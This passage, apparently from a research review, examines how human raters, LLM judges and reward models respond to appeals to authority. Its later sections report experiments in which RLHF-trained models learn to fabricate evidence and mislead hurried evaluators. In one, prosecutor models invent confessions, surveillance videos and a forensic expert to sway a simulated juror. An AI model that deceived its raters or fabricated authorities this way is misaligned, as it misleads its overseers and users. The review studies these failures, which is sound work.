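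The invented 15% may also be too favorable to the statisticians. Most of the statisticians and epidemiologists in the 2022 survey by Lytsy and colleagues made a similar mistake, and a professional who shares a misconception lacks the knowledge needed to reject it.

The reason experts do better affects how a developer should choose raters. If they do better because they know the answers, the developer has to find people who know each subject, and a statistician will be of little use for questions about drug doses. If it is because professional training has made them wary, the developer might teach lay raters the same wariness. Experts may also know the authority itself, as the health workers in Rajasthan knew their own guidelines.

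Researchers could separate the effect of knowing the facts from the effect of professional habits by first giving half of the lay raters a short explanation of why a p-value isn't the probability of the null hypothesis. If "Statisticians agree" still raised these raters' approval of the wrong answer much more than it raised the statisticians', knowing the answer couldn't fully explain the difference. Researchers could also ask the statisticians about dermatology, where they still have their professional habits but don't know the facts.

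The choice of questions could hide the gap or reverse it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with a model's wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers only 67.2%. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. On questions like these, an appeal could raise lay raters' agreement with wrong answers by at most about 22 points, but it could raise agreement much more among experts who would otherwise reject most of those answers.

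### The closest experiment: irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have run an experiment close to the missing one, but without a language model. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation, which gave a mechanism, or a bad one, which only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned irrelevant brain research.

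One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", which is the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The irrelevant addition cited brain scans and attributed the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe. It resembles "studies show" in relying on the standing of a science without giving a reason relevant to the claim, though it is not quite an appeal to experts.

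The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 on a scale from −3 to 3. It also raised the students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

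Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* objects that the groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience, and that nobody can say whether an effect of about one point on a seven-point scale is large. A study also has to test the difference between the groups directly, because an effect that is statistically significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both.

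Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, tested this effect online with 430 participants, who ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each participant rated up to four explanations: one good and one bad with irrelevant neuroscience, and one of each without it. The neuroscience raised ratings mainly among participants with less expertise (p < 0.001 for the difference).

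Two other results fit the usual picture less well. Participants at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but the difference was surprisingly small, and Väth and colleagues did not find that it grew with expertise. They also did not find, at any level, that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. Less expert raters therefore seem to have become more lenient toward any explanation that mentioned the brain, more than they became worse at telling good explanations from bad. The experiment may have been too small to detect subtler effects. Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but had 430, of whom only 84 had a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field.

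Their scale of expertise also mixed schooling with knowledge of neuroscience. People moved up the scale by finishing high school, then by earning any university degree, then by earning one in the natural sciences. The difference between the top and bottom of the scale may therefore partly reflect general education.

General reasoning ability, at least, does not seem to protect people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students. In the first, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, students with better analytical skills were just as prone to the effect. Irrelevant social science did not raise the ratings, so the extra length can't explain the effect.

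The effect also varies with the material. Väth and colleagues report a classroom experiment repeated over many years with a total of 887 second- and third-year biology and biochemistry undergraduates. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. It barely changed the bad explanation's average (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it), even though the students were not neuroscientists.

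### How the two groups rate model answers

Research on language models has mostly compared what lay and expert raters approve of, without adding or removing an appeal. An early example is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The three researchers instructed several models, all now obsolete, to write either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

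The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers written with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

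The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when they described their own labels, which was appropriate because they had no professional training in the subjects of the news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides they labelled. They checked the answers carefully, but they also knew what the study was testing. The result is better evidence about quick and careful checking than about lay people and experts. It also concerns tone rather than appeals to authority. Some of the assertive answers may have contained such appeals, since the models were told to write as if they were very knowledgeable, but nobody counted them.

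Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users for each field chose the better answer in every pair. GPT-4 also chose, first with ordinary instructions and then when told to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often each group agreed with GPT-4's overall choice.

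| | Lay users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Diet, ordinary GPT-4 | 80% | 64% |
| Diet, GPT-4 as an expert | 76% | 68% |
| Mental health, ordinary GPT-4 | 80% | 60% |
| Mental health, GPT-4 as an expert | 76% | 64% |

Giving GPT-4 an expert persona moved it away from the lay users and towards the specialists in both fields. However, every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, or one request out of 25, so each shift may reflect a single request. The gap between lay users and specialists is larger, and Szymanski and colleagues report it as highly significant (p < 0.0001). But a result that strong is only plausible if the test treated all ten people's choices on the same request as independent.

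Specialists agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but their written reasons suggest that knowledge affected their choices. One dietitian rejected an answer because it made a misleading claim about carbohydrates, while GPT-4 often passed over such errors and praised answers for being detailed. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 resembles lay users because its developers trained it on lay preferences. The specialists may also have read more carefully because they had to explain every choice, while the lay users seem to have answered only the overall question. These results don't show whether lay users approved more wrong answers, because nobody marked the answers as right or wrong.

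The medical comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally, while the physicians saw clear differences and preferred ChatGPT. But the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, because the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice.

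The relation between the two sets of ratings also varied by model. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, so laypeople were responding to accuracy or to something correlated with it. With ChatGPT, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay raters notice a specific fault when asked to look for it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters checked whether replies did this, comforted the poster or offered another way to see the situation.

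| Behaviour | Lay raters noticed it when present | Lay raters correctly marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 86% | 59% |
| Offering another view | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the writer's account | 60% | 86% |

These figures use the majority vote of about three lay raters per reply and count only cases where both trained raters agreed. The 60% is 18 of 30 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. Their kappa for it was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting. Since their shared judgement served as the answer key, the study can't show how often a trained rater would miss endorsement.

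The study includes a small test of an expert persona, although the behavior it examines, endorsing someone's account, isn't a factual error or an appeal to authority and is sometimes the right thing to do. For some of the replies, GPT-5.6 was instructed to act as a licensed therapist. Lay raters, who didn't know about the instruction, gave these replies an average helpfulness of 2.78 out of 4, compared with 2.73 for replies written without a persona. The ratings were nearly the same even though the persona changed how the model responded.

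### When experts approve too

Expert raters, like lay raters, sometimes prefer models' answers to those written by professionals. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to real questions about mental health. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than answers written by therapists. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic, useful and correct than answers experienced physicians had given on an online forum.

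These experts may well have been right. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that clinicians who checked models' answers generally reported no major harmful errors, only occasional inaccuracies. The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study flagged made-up facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model. We would expect high approval when most of the answers are good, and samples with so few wrong answers provide little evidence of how often either group would approve a wrong one.

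Raters may be judging the source as well as the answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience correctly identified the chatbot's answers 98.6% to 100% of the time. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, and the physicians' 77. Wang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were poor at telling the two apart. When raters recognise the source, an expert who distrusts chatbots and a lay rater who admires them will give different scores even if they think equally well of the content.

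Two studies cover only the lay side of this comparison. In *But it sounded confident*, people largely agreed with a chatbot's accurate medical advice, but their response to inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism to considerable agreement, depending on the scenario. The lay approval rate in a study with only one or two questions could therefore depend heavily on which questions it used. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), 180 online participants saw social media posts about medicine and found them more credible when the sender's name included "Dr." or "MD". A title alone therefore has some effect on a general audience, but the experiment had no physician group, so it can't show whether doctors would respond less.

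### Experts who follow wrong advice

The most direct evidence that experts are susceptible to appeals to authority concerns cited sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

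The table covers cases where the model and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. It shows how often the physician dropped a wrong answer for the model's right one, or gave up a right answer when the model was wrong.

| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first | 8% (2 of 25) | 65% (15 of 23) |

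When a source appeared to support the advice, physicians accepted right advice 43 points more often and gave way to wrong advice 57 points more often. These physicians had expertise in the subject, had already answered correctly, and had looked at the sources, which participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely did. Most still gave up the right answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

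The physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of citations. A physician who already found the model's answer tempting may have been more willing to judge its sources supportive. Wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more plausible in themselves. The bottom row has only 48 cases, although the difference there is too large to be explained by chance.

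Following the model also helped the physicians overall. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a similar result for physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays, who gained considerably from correct AI advice that marked the relevant part of the image. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it shows what a physician can lose by being too suspicious but doesn't measure the harm of trusting too much.

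Experts can also rate advice lower and still be misled by it. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less experience of the task did not. Yet wrong advice made participants' diagnoses less accurate under either label. If the same happens with appeals to authority, a study that collects only quality ratings could overstate how well experts resist those appeals when making decisions.

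Experts also don't reliably check what they could check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. They examined the answers carefully in other ways, but only one set out to verify the citations. The others came across incorrect ones by accident. Time pressure would presumably make such checks rarer, though none of these studies tested experts under time limits.

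Expertise also seems to be limited to a person's own field. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted scientific conclusions as applying more narrowly than laypeople did, but experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. This matters for studies that put all "experts" in one group. Afolabi and colleagues' five physicians came from specialties including general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, but all rated the same random sample of questions from a general medical forum. An anaesthetist judging an answer about a rash knows more than most patients do, but may have to take a phrase like "dermatologists recommend" on trust.

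## Automated raters and training on ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers get many of their ratings from programs. Some of these raters are ordinary language models that read two answers and pick the better one. Others are reward models, which give each answer a score. If a rater favours appeals to authority, the model trained on its ratings can learn the same preference, even if no person saw the answers.

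### Moving references to the worse answer

Automated raters are easier to test than people because they can judge the same answer with and without an appeal, and the first judgment won't affect the second. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests automated raters for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the authority test, they used a language model to remove citations and similar references from the better answer and add some to the worse one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. In the paper's illustration, an answer cites volume 4 of the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" for the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

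The researchers then counted how many correct verdicts the rewriting spoiled:

bias sensitivity = (verdicts that went from right to wrong) / (verdicts that were right at first)

A verdict is "right" if it matches the human preference, which isn't always for the true answer. The formula excludes pairs that the rater misjudged from the start, since those mistakes may come from ignorance rather than bias.

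The table shows the results for five of the 18 raters. The last one is a reward model.

| Rater | References | Confident tone | Agreeing with or flattering the user | Claim that most people prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
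| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 3.6% | 6.3% | 13.7% | not tested |

References turned more than a quarter of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts into incorrect ones, but only about 10 of Claude's 321. A confident tone overturned more correct verdicts than references did in every row, although some of the differences are small. All of these raters are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be even less affected by references.

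Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps raters resist bias in general, but their figures for references are less clear. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was fooled more often (10.6%) than Kimi K2 Instruct (5.8%), which doesn't.

The test probably understates the effect of references because of how the researchers filtered the pairs. To make sure the rewriting had not made the worse answer actually better, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge all 500 rewritten pairs and kept only the 380 on which it still agreed with the human preference. This would also have removed any pair in which the new reference led Gemini to prefer the worse answer.

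Raters sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the bias. Across all 12 tests, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, a net loss of only 93 in 4,504. The same counts for GPT-3.5 were 1,087 and 118, so biases explain far more of its changes.

The authority test also can't measure the approval lift separately for right and wrong answers, because both answers in a pair change at once. A rater might have penalized the better answer for losing its references, rewarded the worse one for gaining them, or done both.

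A cue that rarely changes a reward model's verdicts can still affect training, because training uses the model's scores. The Skywork model in the table scored the better answer 9.15 points above the worse one before the changes and 8.54 points above it afterwards, averaged over the nine biases that apply to it. If the whole fall of 0.61 points came from a cue in the worse answer, that cue would multiply the answer's odds by e^0.61, or about 1.8, in the first section's simplified account of training with β set to 1. References alone may have a smaller effect than this average, and real training uses many different values of β.

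### When a false authority seemed to help

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on two kinds of task. In one, a model chose the better of two answers, and the researchers scored its choice against a recorded preference. In the other, it answered an exam question with ten options and a known answer. The researchers then added a statement that lent authority to a wrong answer or, in a separate experiment, a claim that most people favoured it.

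The table gives the average accuracy of the five models. The first four rows are sets of paired answers, and the last four are exam subjects.

| Test | Accuracy before and after adding authority | Accuracy before and after adding a majority claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 66% → 74% | 73% → 35% |
| Orca | 71% → 73% | 72% → 46% |
| Python | 75% → 74% | 76% → 57% |
| Truthy | 65% → 64% | 64% → 47% |
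| Mathematics | 61% → 47% | 57% → 53% |
| Chemistry | 55% → 39% | 50% → 50% |
| History | 68% → 51% | 73% → 71% |
| Psychology | 77% → 66% | 79% → 77% |

On the Emerton pairs, accuracy rose by 8 points when the wrong answer was changed to cite an authority. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt a model to check the answer more carefully, but they didn't test this. An out-of-place reference could also make an answer worse, in which case a good rater should mark it down.

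The gain may not be real, however. Without any added statement, GPT-4o's accuracy on Emerton was 66% in the authority experiment but between 76% and 80% in the paper's three other experiments. Its 80% with the false authority is within that range. Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because only 14% of GPT-4o's verdicts changed and its accuracy rose by 14 points, so nearly every change must have been a correction. The set-up may have differed between the experiments.

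The losses on exam questions are more convincing. In all four subjects, average accuracy with the false authority was below every average the paper reports without an added statement. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics, where it could work out the answer, but 17 in history. On one chemistry question the researchers examined, it began with the right answer but switched to the one with the citation. Many of the dermatology physicians did much the same when a source seemed to support the model.

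Majority claims made models much worse at comparing answers but only slightly worse at answering exam questions, while authority claims had nearly the opposite effect. This is partly reasonable. When the task is to predict which answer people prefer, a report that most people prefer one of them is relevant evidence, while an expert's opinion is more relevant to a question about chemistry. But the models were wrong to give so much weight to a report they could not verify.

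### Endorsements outside the answer

An appeal to authority in an answer is part of what the rater is supposed to judge. If an answer begins "Statisticians agree", the rater can treat that as an unsupported claim by the answer's writer. A prompt can also include a statement, outside either answer, that an expert or a crowd favours one of the answers. The rater may take this as information from the developer, who presumably has no reason to mislead it.

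Several of the results above concern endorsements of the second kind. For the majority test in JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues left both answers unchanged and added a statement to the prompt that most people preferred the worse one. Wang and colleagues illustrate authority bias with a question asking which element has the symbol Na. The options include sodium and nitrogen, and a separate line reports that a renowned Harvard chemist says the answer is nitrogen. A model that chooses nitrogen because of this line is deferring to a source in its instructions. It might still reject the same claim in an answer it was asked to rate.

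The endorser's standing can matter too, as it did for the signed notes in *Position Matters More Than Channel*. But that experiment measured errors in a model's own answers, so it doesn't show how much a professor's name would raise the rating of someone else's answer.

Deferring to a source is also different from agreeing with the user, and the JudgeBiasBench table shows that the two don't always go together. o4-mini's correct verdicts became wrong more than twice as often when the worse answer flattered or agreed with the user as when that answer cited references. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly more vulnerable to references than to flattery or agreement. A developer who trains a rater to stop rewarding flattery therefore can't assume that it will also stop rewarding citations.

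In ordinary training, a reward model receives a question and an answer, with no added note about an expert's opinion. The question itself can still contain an endorsement, for example when a user writes "my doctor says this is safe, is it?" Showing a rater the votes of earlier raters can also introduce endorsements, and the steep losses from majority claims suggest that developers should avoid it.

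### Telling a rater to resist authority

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to make the models more resistant. The first used instructions that named the biases and warned, among other things, that titles and citations can mislead. The second only told the models to reflect on whether they were biased. The third gave them five worked examples of ignoring a false authority.

On chemistry questions with a false authority, average accuracy rose from 39% to 53% with the warning, to 55% with the request to reflect, and to 51% with the examples. Accuracy without any authority had been 55%, so the request to reflect seems to have restored all the lost accuracy. The methods did not help every model, and the examples lowered the accuracy of one, a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, from 38% to 31%.

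These gains don't prove that the models learned to discount authority, because the researchers report accuracy with the new instructions only on prompts that contained the false authority. The instructions may have improved the models' accuracy in general. This almost certainly happened on the Truthy pairs, where the false authority had lowered accuracy by only 1 point, from 65% to 64%, and the worked examples raised it to 78%.

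Instructions are of little use for a reward model that only outputs a score. Zhou and colleagues instead trained raters on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature, so that the feature no longer predicted which answer was better. They report that this reduced bias and largely preserved the raters' general ability.

### Training for hurried evaluators

Whether raters' weaknesses change the models trained on their ratings is a separate question. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early and much-cited experiment on it. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. They trained small models, now long out of date, and asked people to evaluate the models' answers before and after training.

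In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could look at the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, and most people would need far more than three minutes to read it. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

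The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on evaluations of similar arguments and once with a more general one based on users' votes between chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
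|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between the two options. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

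In the first column, evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more lenient in general. About half of the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers should by itself have raised total approval by about 12 points. Total approval rose by only 6 points, which suggests that evaluators approved fewer right answers than before. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers calculated approval of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

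The researchers also read the arguments to find out what had changed. They describe invented or selectively chosen evidence, more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and subtler reasoning errors. They have no category for appeals to authority and didn't count them.

In one of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked about the effects of open-access publishing. It presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with economic estimates credited to named researchers. The paper classes this as fabricated evidence and says that it made the answer appear authoritative. The evaluator agreed with the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics" supported it. The evaluator mentioned the numbers but not the researchers, so it is impossible to tell whether the names made any difference.

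### The dispute over the reading task

Other researchers later examined the experiment's code and found that the set-up made it very hard for the reading model to learn to be right. The reward models never saw the passages during training, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened and full versions, and in about 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and then defend the guess. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

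The critics repeated one version of the reading experiment, with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose above 70% during training instead of staying near chance. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy again stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't recruit human evaluators or repeat the other versions, so they haven't shown how persuasive the corrected model's wrong answers would be.

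The original researchers replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They said that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that shortening long texts is common in popular training software. They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether the resulting deception counted as unintended.

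This reply is a better reason to hide the passage from the reward model than from the answering model. A hurried evaluator may not read the text, but that doesn't suggest the answering model would also have skipped it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that training can make a model more convincing when neither the model nor its rater has access to the truth, but much weaker evidence about training in which the model could earn the same reward by being right.

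In a further test, the original researchers rewarded correctness itself. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This also suggests that an imperfect reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

### Rewarding a change of belief

In a more recent experiment, Wei and colleagues trained small language models to play the prosecutor in their game based on historical London trials, using a reward that did not depend on the truth. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability that the defendant was guilty after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The juror was either "neutral", starting at 50%, or "stubborn", starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

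Before training, the two main models raised the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 49 and 37 points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

They did so largely by inventing evidence. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor was instructed to be honest. After training, the smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with a stubborn one. Fabrication also spread to conversations the models hadn't been trained on, in which a seller tried to get a buyer to a house viewing or a nutritionist advised a patient.

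A sceptical juror can make matters worse by showing the prosecutor what evidence to invent, as happened in one trial about a stolen bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and explained that it had seen no eyewitness evidence and no confession. In the next round, the prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection end in 1913.

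In a forgery case, the other model invented a forensic document examiner who had supposedly matched the ink, paper and tools used in the forgeries to the defendant's possessions. The juror had no good way to resist this appeal to authority, because its instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever it revealed "is always true".

### What training did to appeals to authority

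The invented examiner is a single example, and the experiment provides less evidence about appeals to authority in general. Wei and colleagues tracked 11 unacceptable techniques during training. These include authority impersonation (speaking as the court, for example) but not citing experts or other trusted sources, so the training results can't show whether the prosecutors began citing experts more often.

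Authority impersonation was among the six unacceptable techniques that the models used most. The researchers say that the use of false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe grew most, but they don't single out impersonation.

A second analysis covers all 42 techniques on their list. The researchers collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror and measured how closely the use of each technique went with the juror's final belief. Some cases are easier to prosecute than others, and some models and prompts are more persuasive, so they subtracted the averages for each case and for each combination of model and prompt:

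association = correlation(adjusted use of the technique, adjusted final belief)

Three unacceptable techniques, the same ones that had grown most in training, were among those most strongly associated with larger changes of belief. Logical appeals and anchoring (giving a first figure or fact as a reference point) were also associated with larger changes. Wei and colleagues don't single out expert endorsement, authority endorsement or authority impersonation as especially effective, and nothing they report suggests that the juror gave special weight to an expert's name.

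However, the categories could hide such an effect. The forensic examiner counts as false information, and a labelling model might also mark it as expert endorsement. If many of the six fabricated claims per game were invented experts, part of the reward for fabrication would have been for appeals to authority. To find out, someone would have to sort the fabricated claims by type, such as experts, documents and objects, and compare how far each type moved the juror.

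The researchers took claims the prosecutor had fabricated at different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. Models from later stages accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did, and all of them made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked outside it. A model that cites an expert who doesn't exist may therefore not be lying, if lying means saying something it can recognise as false.

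### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the models persuasive without the fabrication. Telling the prosecutor which techniques it could and couldn't use reduced the number of unacceptable techniques per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. First training the models on 614 examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, in which the prosecutor used no unacceptable techniques, reduced the number further. But once training for persuasion began, both models soon returned to the unacceptable techniques. They sometimes listed the rules correctly in their written reasoning just before breaking them.

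The researchers had more success when they changed the reward:

reward = gain in belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of unacceptable techniques used

With this penalty, a forbidden technique improves the score only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 points. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 90 points, so using three forbidden techniques would cancel even the largest possible gain.

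After 200 steps, guidance and penalties together had cut the number of unacceptable techniques by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Adding the clean demonstrations increased the cuts to 72% and 60%. The models trained with all three measures also became 31% and 49% more persuasive. These gains are smaller than the roughly 76% and 132% from the original training, although the starting prompts were different. The researchers judge the resulting balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

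The penalty worked better against coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distortion, which includes fabrication. This may be partly because the penalty counts each technique only once per game, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, though the researchers didn't try it.

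Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting false claims, but they used about as many unacceptable techniques as before. This suggests that a model could learn that a source doesn't exist and still cite it in an appeal to authority, unless it is penalised for doing so.

None of these measures discourages appeals to authority as such. A prosecutor could still write "experts agree" without being penalised, unless the labelling model counted it as a fabrication. Penalties on other techniques might even lead prosecutors to use such phrases more. Wei and colleagues report no results on this.

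### From a simulated juror to human approval

The juror in these trials was a language model that had been told to believe the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that human approval would favour the same techniques. A person might have dismissed the surveillance video. Wei and colleagues list the simulated juror among the study's limitations. Using a second language model as the juror produced similar trade-offs between persuasion and honesty, but that model may share the first one's weaknesses.

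The reward also differed from approval because the juror reported a belief about guilt instead of judging an answer. Since the prosecutor always argued for conviction, the game can't show whether training helps true claims as much as false ones.

The 2024 experiment had human evaluators and known answers, but the researchers didn't count appeals to authority. So neither experiment shows that people's ratings make models appeal to authority more often. A direct test would start with a reward model trained on human ratings. Researchers could add "Statisticians agree" to right and wrong answers and record how much each score changed. They could then use the reward model to train a language model, and count how often it used such phrases before and after training. If adding the phrase raised scores but the language model didn't use such phrases more often, training probably reinforced easier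 ways to earn the reward, such as writing longer answers.
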